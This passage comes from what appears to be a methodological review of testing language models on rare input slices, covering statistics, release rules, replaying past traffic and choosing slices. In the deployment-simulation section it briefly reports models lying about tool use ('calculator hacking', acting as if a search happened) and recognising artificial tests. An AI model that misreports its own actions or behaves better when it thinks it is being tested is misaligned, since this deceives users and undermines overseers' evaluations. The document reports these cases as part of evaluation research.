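Separate tail tests would be redundant if the model with the best ordinary score also did best on unusual inputs. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found something close to this in image classification. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy on shifted data, such as photographs from a different collection. The results often fell almost exactly on a straight line when plotted on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

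One of their tests resembles a tail evaluation. The models classified satellite images from later years, and the researchers scored each model by its accuracy on the world region where it did worst. Accuracy on familiar images explained 98.4% of the variation in this score across 162 models.

The pattern failed on images of breast tissue from a hospital absent from the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than chance, to 95% on images from the new one. A developer cannot tell from the familiar data alone which of these two patterns a new kind of input will follow.

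Even a very close fit may not show which of two good candidates is better. Suppose that most models' accuracy on the shifted data lies between 63% and 91%. If the line explains 98% of the variation, a model near 80% still typically lies about two points above or below the line. Two finalists may differ by less than that on the familiar data, so the line would not reliably predict which is better on the shifted data.

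For language models, the strongest evidence that separate tests are redundant comes from a study of reworded questions. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each question was presented in 24 ways, for example by paraphrasing it or adding random characters. A model counted as robust on a question if its answer never changed. Average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness, and the paper suggests that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

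Much of that correlation probably comes from differences between the datasets, which range from judging film reviews to graduate-level science. A developer choosing a model for one task needs to compare models within a dataset, where the correlation looks weaker. On the film reviews, the models' accuracy ranged from 95% to 97%, but their robustness ranged from 81% to 94%. On one set of reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in performance and by 22 points in robustness. The study also did not test rare topics.

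Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warned that including models from many years raises such figures. A 2025 model will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, but a developer usually has to choose between models of the same age.

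Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the shared factor. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may be working separately on every skill that customers want. If the second explanation is right, a high score on popular benchmarks is weak evidence of how a model will perform on a rare slice that no developer has worked on. The post finds slight support for the second explanation in Anthropic's Claude models, which were unusually good at agent tasks but not at advanced mathematics.

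In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested checkpoints on seven unfamiliar datasets. To remove the effect of ordinary accuracy, they predicted each checkpoint's accuracy on each dataset from its accuracy on familiar data, then recorded how far the actual result was above or below the prediction. If models had a general ability to handle unfamiliar inputs, a checkpoint that beat the prediction on one dataset would tend to beat it on the others.

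One study found that the correlation between results on two unfamiliar datasets could be positive for one model and negative for another, with no consistent pattern. The largest OPT model scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. The study covered a single task and models of at most 32 billion parameters, but its results are a reason not to treat one tail test as representative of the whole tail when choosing a checkpoint.

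### How much a small slice can show

Average scores often fail to separate the leading models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, judged 29 of 60 language benchmarks to be highly saturated, meaning that the scores of the top five models were too close to distinguish reliably. This count depends on a cautious assumption about sample size. To prevent very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions, so a 10,000-question test counted as if it had 100. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) estimated three underlying abilities from leaderboard results and found that, for each ability, any of the five highest-scoring models could plausibly be the best.

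Dividing a test into slices can reveal differences that cancel in the average, but each slice has fewer questions, so its score is less precise. If a model gets 90% of 200 questions right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 points, and the 95% margin of error is about ±4 points. The margin for the difference between two such models, tested on separate sets of questions, is about ±6 points.

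Testing many slices adds false alarms. Suppose a developer compares a candidate with the current model on 100 slices and flags every difference that is significant at the 5% level. Even if the models are equally good on every slice, the developer will flag about five by chance, and the probability of at least one false alarm is 99%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the developer tests each slice at the 0.05% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but with 200 questions per slice, only gaps of more than about 10 points would count. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × k/100, where k is its position in the list, then flags that slice and all those before it. If the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.004, for example,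 the first ten slices are all flagged, because the limit at that position is 0.005. The procedure aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices below 5%, which suits a developer who can tolerate investigating a few slices needlessly.

Pooling makes better use of small samples. All 100 slices together contain 20,000 questions, enough to measure average accuracy on them to within about 0.4 points. A developer can also combine each slice's result with the overall average:

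estimate = w × slice accuracy + (1 − w) × overall accuracy, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between slices, and s is the standard error of the slice's result. Suppose overall accuracy is 90%, τ is 3 points, and a slice of 200 questions scores 84%. The weight w is about two thirds and the estimate is 86%. With only 50 questions and the same score, w falls to a third and the estimate rises to 88%. These estimates are more accurate on average than the raw slice scores, but they make a slice with a serious fault look better than it is. A developer should therefore collect more questions on a dangerous slice instead of relying on the pooled estimate.

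Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates also tends to overestimate its accuracy. If 20 models all have a true accuracy of 90%, the best will score about 94% on a 200-question slice by luck. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows an extreme case in image classification, where most of the minority groups used for model selection had only two examples. A long search could find a model that got both right by chance, and the scores used for selection substantially overestimated accuracy on new data. Testing the chosen model on fresh questions removes this bias from the final estimate, but the developer may still have picked the wrong model.

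### Release rules

A developer can turn slice results into a decision by combining them into a weighted score or by setting a limit for each slice. The table shows the results of applying several rules to models A and B.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest overall error | 4.4% | 4.5% | A |
| Lowest cost, with rare errors costing three times as much | 11.4 | 10.1 | B |
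| Highest worst-group accuracy | 75% | 80% | B |
| At most 22% error on rare queries | Fails | Passes | B |
| At most 1.5% error on common queries | Passes | Fails | A |

A weighted score lets strength in one slice make up for weakness in another. A third model that erred on 0.5% of common queries and 22% of rare ones would have a weighted error of 9.7 units per 100 queries and beat B, even though it is worse on rare queries. That is reasonable if the rare queries are about minor films, but not if they are about drug doses. A limit on a slice's error rate prevents this trade, but it ignores how far a model is from the limit, so it can block a model that slightly exceeds it in one slice and is much better everywhere else.

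Setting a minimum accuracy on many slices can block nearly every model, even good ones. Suppose a model is truly 90% accurate on each of 100 slices, and the developer requires at least 86% on every one. With 200 questions per slice, the model has about a 94% chance of missing at least one minimum by luck. If only five slices have minimums, the chance falls to about 13%. This is a reason to set strict minimums only on the few slices where errors could do serious harm, test those slices with more questions, and use a weighted score for the rest. The developer should set the minimums and weights before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to choose ones that favour a preferred model.

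### Replaying past conversations

A developer with access to user traffic can test a candidate on the queries that people actually send. OpenAI researchers describe such a method in Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
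2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the candidate model write the next response.
4. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use another model to count the known kinds.
5. After release, make the same counts on real traffic and compare them with the forecast.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool use. The sample left out business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files.

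OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares the forecasts with two alternatives. The first is Challenging Prompts, a test made up of real user messages that had previously led models to misbehave. The company says it uses this test in launch decisions. The second assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. The first two rows of the table cover three model changes, and the others cover only GPT-5.4.

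| Measure | Deployment simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction, when the rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | Challenging Prompts: 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Correct direction, all changes | 20 of 27 | Challenging Prompts: 16 of 27 |
| Closer estimate of the rate | 6 of 9 | Challenging Prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Closer estimate of the rate | 11 of 20 | Unchanged rates: 9 of 20 |
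| Closer estimate, when the rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 8 of 11 | Unchanged rates: 3 of 11 |

Two things make the 92% figure less impressive. First, a developer learns which rates changed a lot only after release, and so cannot know in advance which forecasts deserve that much confidence. Second, three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts came from one category, extremism, where the test predicted no change because no model failed any prompt.

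Across all 20 categories, the simulation did no better than assuming that rates would stay the same. Its average score was slightly worse, though the difference was well within chance (p = 0.66). The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 responses, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

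Most of the large errors seem to come from a mismatch between the test environment and the live service. When the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, the rates still differed from those in real use. They estimate that a perfect match would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold. Even without that match, the median error across the releases was only 1.5-fold.

A developer could also mistake an ordinary change in what users ask for a difference between models. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI's updates to the service's instructions may explain part of this. A developer choosing between two models can avoid this mistake by giving both the same conversations.

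Outside researchers can use public conversations to forecast how often a model will misbehave, but less accurately. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often.

### Representative samples and chosen slices

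Deployment simulation, which tests a model on a random sample of traffic, shows how often failures occur in use, but the sample contains few examples of any rare input. If a slice makes up one query in 10,000, a developer would need two million conversations to collect 200 examples of it. A tail evaluation can include 200 examples from the start because someone writes or selects the questions, but it doesn't measure how often users ask about such things.

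Hard prompts can therefore give a misleading impression of progress. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on Challenging Prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% to zero, while the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 responses. On extremism, neither model failed on any test prompt, but the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. Both tests were accurate for the inputs they contained, but a developer could not have used either result to predict the failure rate after release.

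Models can also often identify artificial tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the conversations from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. This matters most when identifying a test could lead a model to behave better, and probably matters less for factual recall, such as the name of a village.

A random sample can miss the most dangerous failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%. OpenAI says that, in its experiments, the method could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The estimators for very rare failures described earlier can estimate lower rates, but they also depend on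 which inputs are chosen.

Old traffic also underrepresents tasks the old model handled badly, so a developer who wants to know whether a new model works well in a language with few speakers may have to write the test questions.

The simulation's "fabricated facts" category counts only statements that a model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that they are not, so it would not count an honest mistake about an obscure village. Replaying conversations could measure such mistakes, but the grader would need to look up the right answers, which are hardest to find for rare subjects.

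Whether a developer needs both kinds of test depends on the product. If all errors are about equally harmful, the average error on a large random sample is the right basis for choosing a model, and tail slices mainly help to explain it. If some rare errors are much worse than others, the developer needs chosen slices to measure them and a traffic sample to weight them by how often they occur. One test set can do both. In the example of models A and B, a developer who tests 2,300 common and 1,100 rare queries, then weights the results by their shares of traffic, can also estimate the overall error. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach, like the importance sampling described earlier, for future versions of their method.

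### What developers report at release

Developers often publish test results in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Recent system cards report some slices separately, mostly ones chosen for possible harm. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in 2026, performed much like earlier models overall on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, but their responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm were worse in some respects. A single average could have hidden this decline. Anthropic says it largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives on claude.ai. That change does not automatically protect people who use the model through another company's product.

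OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests from real traffic and from testers trying to cause failures. It also reports improvements in high-severity situations and for users under 18. These safety tests can cover rare and serious cases, but they do not measure whether a model correctly answers questions about obscure subjects or in less common languages.

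Slices chosen in advance also miss problems that nobody has thought of. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and reached users. Williams and colleagues later replayed conversations from before that release and found that their automated search would have detected the behaviour. Because this was one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, the result gives little idea of how many rarer problems the search would miss.

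Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Reporting the number of trials for each slice would make that warning more useful. By the 3/n rule described earlier, a slice with no failures in 300 independent trials may still have a failure rate of 1%.

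## Which rare inputs to test

Dividing queries by 100 languages, 50 subjects and 10 time periods produces 50,000 slices. Testing each slice with 200 questions would take ten million in total, and each further distinction, such as the user's dialect, multiplies the number again. Developers can therefore test only a small selection of slices, and they have no agreed rule for choosing them. Badhe and colleagues recommend dividing tests by frequency, by how critical the subject is or by "representational importance", but they do not explain how to weigh these against each other.

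### A priority score

One way to compare slices is to estimate how much extra harm each one causes:

priority = share of traffic × excess error × cost per error × chance that the error goes unnoticed.

Excess error is the error rate on the slice minus the rate on common queries. The last factor is a simplification because it treats an error as harmless if the user notices it. The table applies the score to three invented slices.

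| Slice | Queries per million | Excess error | Cost per error | Chance unnoticed | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases | 200 | 30% | 50 | 80% | 2,400 |
| Events of the past month | 20,000 | 10% | 1 | 50% | 1,000 |
| Questions in Amharic | 1,000 | 40% | 2 | 50% | 400 |

Rare diseases come first in the testing order, even though they make up only one query in 5,000. This ranking depends on a guess that an error about a rare disease is 50 times as harmful as one about recent events. If it is less than about 21 times as harmful, recent events come first.

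The score also requires an error rate, which the developer has not yet measured, but a pilot test can give a rough estimate. With 50 questions and an error rate of 30%, the margin of error is about ±13 points. That is precise enough to tell a serious problem from a minor one, but not to rank two slices with similar error rates.

The ranking also depends on how finely the developer divides the queries. Splitting recent events into ten equal subjects would give each a priority of 100, below Amharic, even though the model would make the same errors. So the score is only useful for comparing slices of similar breadth. Slices can also overlap, as when a question about a rare disease is in Amharic, so adding their scores would count some errors twice.

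### Frequency, severity or equal treatment

A developer who prioritises inputs by frequency starts with recent events. Replaying a random sample of past conversations follows this rule automatically. *LPFQA* makes a related argument for taking questions from professional forums, and criticises Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, because its questions may not represent what ordinary users need. But a strict frequency rule gives the rarest inputs the least attention.

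If we rank the tests by how severe an error would be, rare diseases come first, then Amharic, then recent events. Badhe and colleagues lean towards this approach for law and medicine, where they argue that general exams miss the rare cases that matter most. But severity alone would give top priority to a disastrous error on a question that nobody asks.

Equal treatment of groups puts Amharic first, because its speakers get worse answers on every subject. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, use a formula that covers both this rule and the frequency rule. Each language l has the weight

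d_l = n_l^τ / Σ n^τ,

where n_l is its number of speakers and the sum runs over all languages. With τ = 1, a language with 100 million speakers counts 100 times as much as one with a million. With τ = 0.5 it counts ten times as much, and with τ = 0 the two count equally. The overall score is Σ d_l u_l, where u_l is performance in language l divided by the best possible performance.

The choice of τ changes which languages' improvement would raise the score most. Weighting by speakers favours Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish because any improvement reaches many people, even though existing systems already served these languages fairly well. An intermediate weighting favours Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, among others. Equal weights favour the languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri. A developer could apply the same exponent to the traffic shares in the priority score. With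 an exponent of one half, Amharic moves ahead of recent events, although rare diseases stay first.

Weighting all languages equally can be hard to defend in extreme cases, because a speaker of a language with 500 speakers would count 100,000 times as much as a speaker of one with 50 million. The low scores Blasi and colleagues found with equal weights are also partly due to missing tests, since the question-answering benchmarks they used covered at most 17 of the world's roughly 6,500 languages.

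*GlobalBench* (2023) reports two scores for each task, one that weights languages by their number of speakers and one that weights them equally. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a study of Indian languages, adds a Gini coefficient, which is zero when performance is the same in every language. A model that failed equally in all of them would also get zero, so the coefficient is useful only alongside a measure of performance itself.

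### Languages and local knowledge

Badhe and colleagues sort rare knowledge into four groups: linguistic, cultural, specialist and temporal. In the linguistic group, they report severe drops in performance on African languages such as Amharic and Sepedi. One cause is that tokenizers built mainly for English break words in these languages into many short pieces, which makes the words harder to learn.

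They also cite work by Shen and others, which found that in languages with little training text, models were more likely to produce unsafe content and were worse at following instructions. A language slice made up only of factual questions would miss both problems.

A whole language may be too broad a category to test. Blasi and colleagues found that question-answering performance was about 10% lower for speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya. Performance differed little among the spoken varieties of Arabic, although it was lower for all of them than for Modern Standard Arabic. Testing one spoken variety might therefore represent the others reasonably well in Arabic, but not in Swahili. The systems tested date from 2021 or earlier, so a developer would need to repeat the comparison with a current model.

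Tests of cultural knowledge often change the language along with the culture. Badhe and colleagues report that models in the BLEnD study did well on questions about everyday culture in the United States and much worse on questions about Ethiopian culture in Amharic. The drop could come from the subject, the language or both. Asking about each culture in each language would separate the two effects. Both probably matter, since the models in Aijaz and colleagues' study knew few facts about Arab culture in either language tested but generally did better in English.

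Some cultural questions have no agreed right answer. Badhe and colleagues cite research in which models reflected the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people more than those of other groups. An error rate cannot measure this skew, so the priority score applies only if the developer first decides what a good answer would be.

### Specialist subjects, recent news and old records

In medicine, the survey by Badhe and colleagues describes MIMIC-RD, a study in which open-source models failed to predict about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt listed the relevant signs and symptoms. This error rate is high, and diagnostic errors can be serious. But the survey gives no matching figure for common diseases, so the 60% can't be treated as excess error. Some diagnoses are hard to make from a written description whether or not the disease is rare.

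In law, the survey contrasts GPT-4's 90th-percentile score on the US bar exam with models' tendency to invent citations when asked about local courts and rarely cited cases. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for submitting such citations, so even lawyers miss at least some of these errors. The bar exam mostly tests general legal reasoning, so a high score is little evidence that a model knows a town's planning rules.

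*LPFQA* has questions from both fields, but few of them. It has 15 questions on law, 16 on medicine and three on data science. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44% overall and 31% on law, while GPT-4o scored 32% and 11%. With so few law questions, the margin of error on Gemini's law score is about ±23 points. The benchmark's makers also added and removed questions according to how many models got them right, so the scores depend on that selection as well as on how rare the knowledge is. A developer of a legal assistant could use the law result as a reason to write a few hundred more questions, but not as an estimate of the error rate.

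The temporal group has two parts, which Badhe and colleagues call "New Tail" (events after a model's training data ends) and "Forgotten Past" (history with little presence on the modern web). A test of recent events soon goes out of date because the next model may have trained on them, so the developer has to write new questions for every release.

Questions about old records stay valid, but few people can check the answers, especially for places whose archives were digitised late. Badhe and colleagues describe models that inserted archaic letters from the wrong period when correcting transcriptions of old manuscripts. The result looks suitably old, so a reader who doesn't know the script would probably accept it.

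### Users in crisis

Someone who is thinking about suicide may write in plain English about common subjects. The case for testing such conversations separately is that they are rare and a bad response can be very harmful. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives some of the few published figures on how common a dangerous type of conversation is. The table compares the August 2025 release of GPT-5 with its October update.

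| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Score on difficult test conversations | Fall in non-compliant responses in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% → 97% | About 80% |

A response is non-compliant if it does not fully meet OpenAI's guidelines for such conversations. For suicide, the share of users includes only those who show explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes messages with implicit signs.

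These small shares still represent many people. *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is over a million people a week.

OpenAI's standard pre-release safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 the company announced that it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies for future models. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in only about one message in 10,000, so the company in effect gave severity more weight than frequency. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5, so it released the model before the expanded tests were ready.

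Improvement on the tests did not always match improvement in real use. Non-compliant responses on psychosis and mania fell by 89% in the test (from 73% to 8%) and by 65% in traffic. The drops were 94% in the test and about 80% in traffic for emotional reliance, and 61% and 65% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to cause bad responses, and it warns that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic.

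The traffic figures are also uncertain. When cases are this rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms to find more of the real cases. The responses are hard to judge too. Clinicians who rated the same response agreed on whether it was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

A slice defined by topic can also miss failures that depend on the length of the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes efforts to keep safeguards reliable in long conversations, and a test of single messages would not check that reliability. OpenAI has since built a test from long conversations that were especially likely to go wrong, and estimates that its newer models stayed more than 95% reliable in them.

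### Changes in who is asking

Besides topic and language, a developer could divide queries by user, place or date. Seegmiller and Preum tested all three in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026). They used English-language prompts from WildChat to create 192 combinations of training and test prompts with different distributions. The training and test prompts differed in date, type of user (how early people joined and how much they wrote), or location, such as California and Tokyo.

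The researchers fine-tuned three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets, which gave 81 models. For each test, they also trained an "oracle" on prompts from the same period, user group or location as the test prompts. GPT-4o then judged which of the two models gave the better response. The average "loss" was 73%, meaning that the oracle won 73% of these comparisons. This does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%, and a losing response could still be good enough for the user.

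| Difference between training and test prompts | Oracle wins | Oracle loses |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 88% | 1% |

The remaining comparisons were mostly ties. The design made the comparison over time easier than the others, so the results may overstate how much more differences between users and places matter than the passage of time. In the comparison over time, the oracle trained on prompts from all periods up to the test date and its rival on the earlier part of the same span, so their training data were similar. In the other comparisons, the two models trained on prompts from entirely separate groups.

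By MAUVE, the paper's main measure of similarity, prompts from different user groups were the most alike of the three kinds (0.61, where random samples scored 0.96), while prompts from different locations scored only 0.05. Yet the oracle won about equally often in both cases. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes, so an oracle trained on that group may have seen near-copies of the test prompts, which could explain why it won so often.

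The models were small and fine-tuned on at most 10,000 prompts each, so a large commercial model trained on data from many kinds of users would probably lose less performance. The study is most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its first customers' queries and then opens the service to a new region. Such a company should test on prompts from the new region before launching there, even if the language and product stay the same.

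### Learning from user complaints

Somebody had to think of each slice described so far. Developers can also look for slices in users' complaints, but most failures do not lead to a complaint. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 English conversations from WildChat and found some kind of failure in 63%. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were clearly visible, and the rest were mixed.

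The 79% of failures without a visible sign probably include some that users noticed, because in the most common type the user simply left. In 63% of all conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without a visible sign fell to 50%. The classifications also come from a model. A second model gave the same label in 94% of cases, but both models could make the same mistakes.

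When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the original prompts to four newer models, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures still had no visible sign, though these conversations had only one turn each.

How often users complain about errors also depends on the subject. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see that it fails. If two slices each produce 1,000 errors, and users complain about 30% of them in one and 5% in the other, a developer who counts complaints would think the first slice is six times as bad. Counting complaints is likely to underestimate the slices where errors go unnoticed, and the priority score is meant to move those slices up the list.

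### Finding slices by clustering errors

An algorithm can search for slices before users complain. The simplest approach takes the inputs a model got wrong and groups them by similarity, and a person then describes what each group has in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether such descriptions are correct. They showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students, who proposed where an object-recognition model was failing. The researchers then collected more photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on the new photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that object.

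The descriptions were correct 73% of the time when students saw groups from the better of two algorithms, 49% with groups from the other, and 35% with a random selection of errors. Only the better algorithm's advantage over the random selection was statistically significant.

Groups that looked convincing were no more reliable. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown fitted the student's description, that description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the average for the two algorithms. The three students who saw the same group all gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time.

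An algorithm that groups similar errors can suggest a weakness that the model doesn't have. Suppose a model recognises 90% of stop signs, both in snow and elsewhere. It will miss about 40 of 400 stop signs photographed in snow. The algorithm may group these errors because the photographs all contain snow, and a reader may conclude that the model fails in snow. The group omits the 360 or so snowy photographs that the model got right, so the reader can't see that it does just as well in snow as elsewhere. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats such groups as a source of hypotheses, and presents a tool that finds all the examples matching a description so that a developer can test each hypothesis.

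The number of groups can also be misleading, because a clustering algorithm often finds more groups when it has more errors to sort. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which automatically searches for questions that a model gets wrong, found more groups of failures in models with higher error rates (a correlation of 0.86). *ProbeLLM* interprets this as evidence that weaker models fail in more different ways, but the larger number of errors could also explain it.

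### Clustering by which models fail

Another approach groups questions that the same models get wrong, even if the questions look nothing alike. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) started with 2,664 benchmark questions and the results of 18 models, and kept the 1,253 that at least one leading model had failed. Clustering these mainly by which models passed and failed produced 25 groups, most of which mixed questions from different benchmarks.

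To check that these groups were not noise, Saban shuffled each model's passes and fails among the questions 1,000 times. The groups fitted the real results better than every shuffled version. However, Saban reused the original groups instead of reclustering each shuffled dataset. Groups made to fit one set of results will nearly always fit a shuffled version worse, even if the original results were random, so this check does not rule out noise.

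Better evidence comes from a test in which Saban left out each model in turn, formed the groups from the other 17, and estimated where the left-out model was weakest. With 50 questions spread across the groups, the estimated ranking of its weaknesses had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.34 for 50 random questions. With 100 questions, spreading them across the benchmarks worked about as well as spreading them across the groups. The method may be useful for a first look at a new model with few questions.

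Saban classed 836 of the 1,253 questions as universal failures. Some may have wrong answer keys, like the faulty benchmark questions Vendrow and colleagues found. A developer should therefore read a sample before treating such a group as evidence of a weakness.

### Capability trees

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, organise a benchmark by the skills it tests. Their method works as follows:

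1. A language model writes a short description of the skill that each question requires.
2. An algorithm groups similar descriptions, then divides each group into smaller ones, until every question has its own branch.
3. A language model names each group by summarising the groups inside it.
4. At each group, starting from the largest, a statistical test checks whether the tested model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold.
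5. The method reports a group as a weakness only if all its sufficiently large subgroups are also below the threshold.

The last step stops the method from reporting "algebra" when the weakness is specifically in abstract algebra. On a set of competition maths problems, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% right on combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% on geometry with trigonometry.

Zeng and colleagues also used the reported weaknesses to create training data. Training an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on this data raised its accuracy on the maths problems 2.5 times as much as training it on the same amount of general maths data. When they applied the trees to questions they had not used to find the weaknesses, accuracy in the weak groups was generally still below the threshold.

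The method tests many groups without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the weaknesses it finds may be false alarms of the kind described earlier. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) had already warned that small samples make many harmless slices look bad, and its search method includes such a correction.

A reported weakness may also come from a flaw in the test. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses, GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models on a group of requests about ethical and inclusive communication. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Training GPT-4 to rank higher on this group would have made it more willing to produce toxic content.

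Capability trees also can't reveal weaknesses the benchmark doesn't test. If the benchmark has no questions in Amharic, the tree won't show that the model does badly in Amharic. A developer needs outside knowledge, such as census figures or advice from specialists, to decide what to add.

### Studies that could settle the choice

The most useful study would test whether the priority score predicts harm. Before a release, a developer could rank 40 slices by the score, by traffic alone and by severity alone. After the release, reviewers would check 500 randomly chosen answers from each slice and record the errors, the harm they caused and whether the user noticed. If the error rate in a slice were 10%, 500 answers would give a margin of about ±2.6 percentage points. The best of the three rankings would be the one closest to the ranking by measured harm.

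Counting user corrections would take less work than checking 20,000 answers, but it would catch a larger share of the errors in subjects like programming, where users notice them easily. The developer could adjust for this by checking a smaller set of answers to see how often users correct errors in each slice. A set of 500 answers would still miss very rare disasters. Studying those would require linking conversations to later events, such as a hospital visit, which is hard to do without invading users' privacy.

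A second study could compare the rules by their results. Researchers could do the same amount of testing and repair work on each of several copies of a small model, choosing inputs by traffic for one copy, by severity for another and by priority score for a third. They would then test all the copies on the same fresh user queries. The study would also show which weaknesses developers can fix with reasonable effort, a factor the priority score leaves out.

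The right value of τ depends on how much a small language should count, which is a question of fairness that neither study could settle. The studies could show how many more errors each value would cause for speakers of larger languages.

Both studies also start from existing traffic, which understates demand for tasks that a model handles badly. To measure this, a developer could offer an improved Amharic model to a random half of the service's Amharic-speaking users and see whether they start asking more questions, and about different things. If they did, the slice's old share of traffic understated how much its speakers needed the service.
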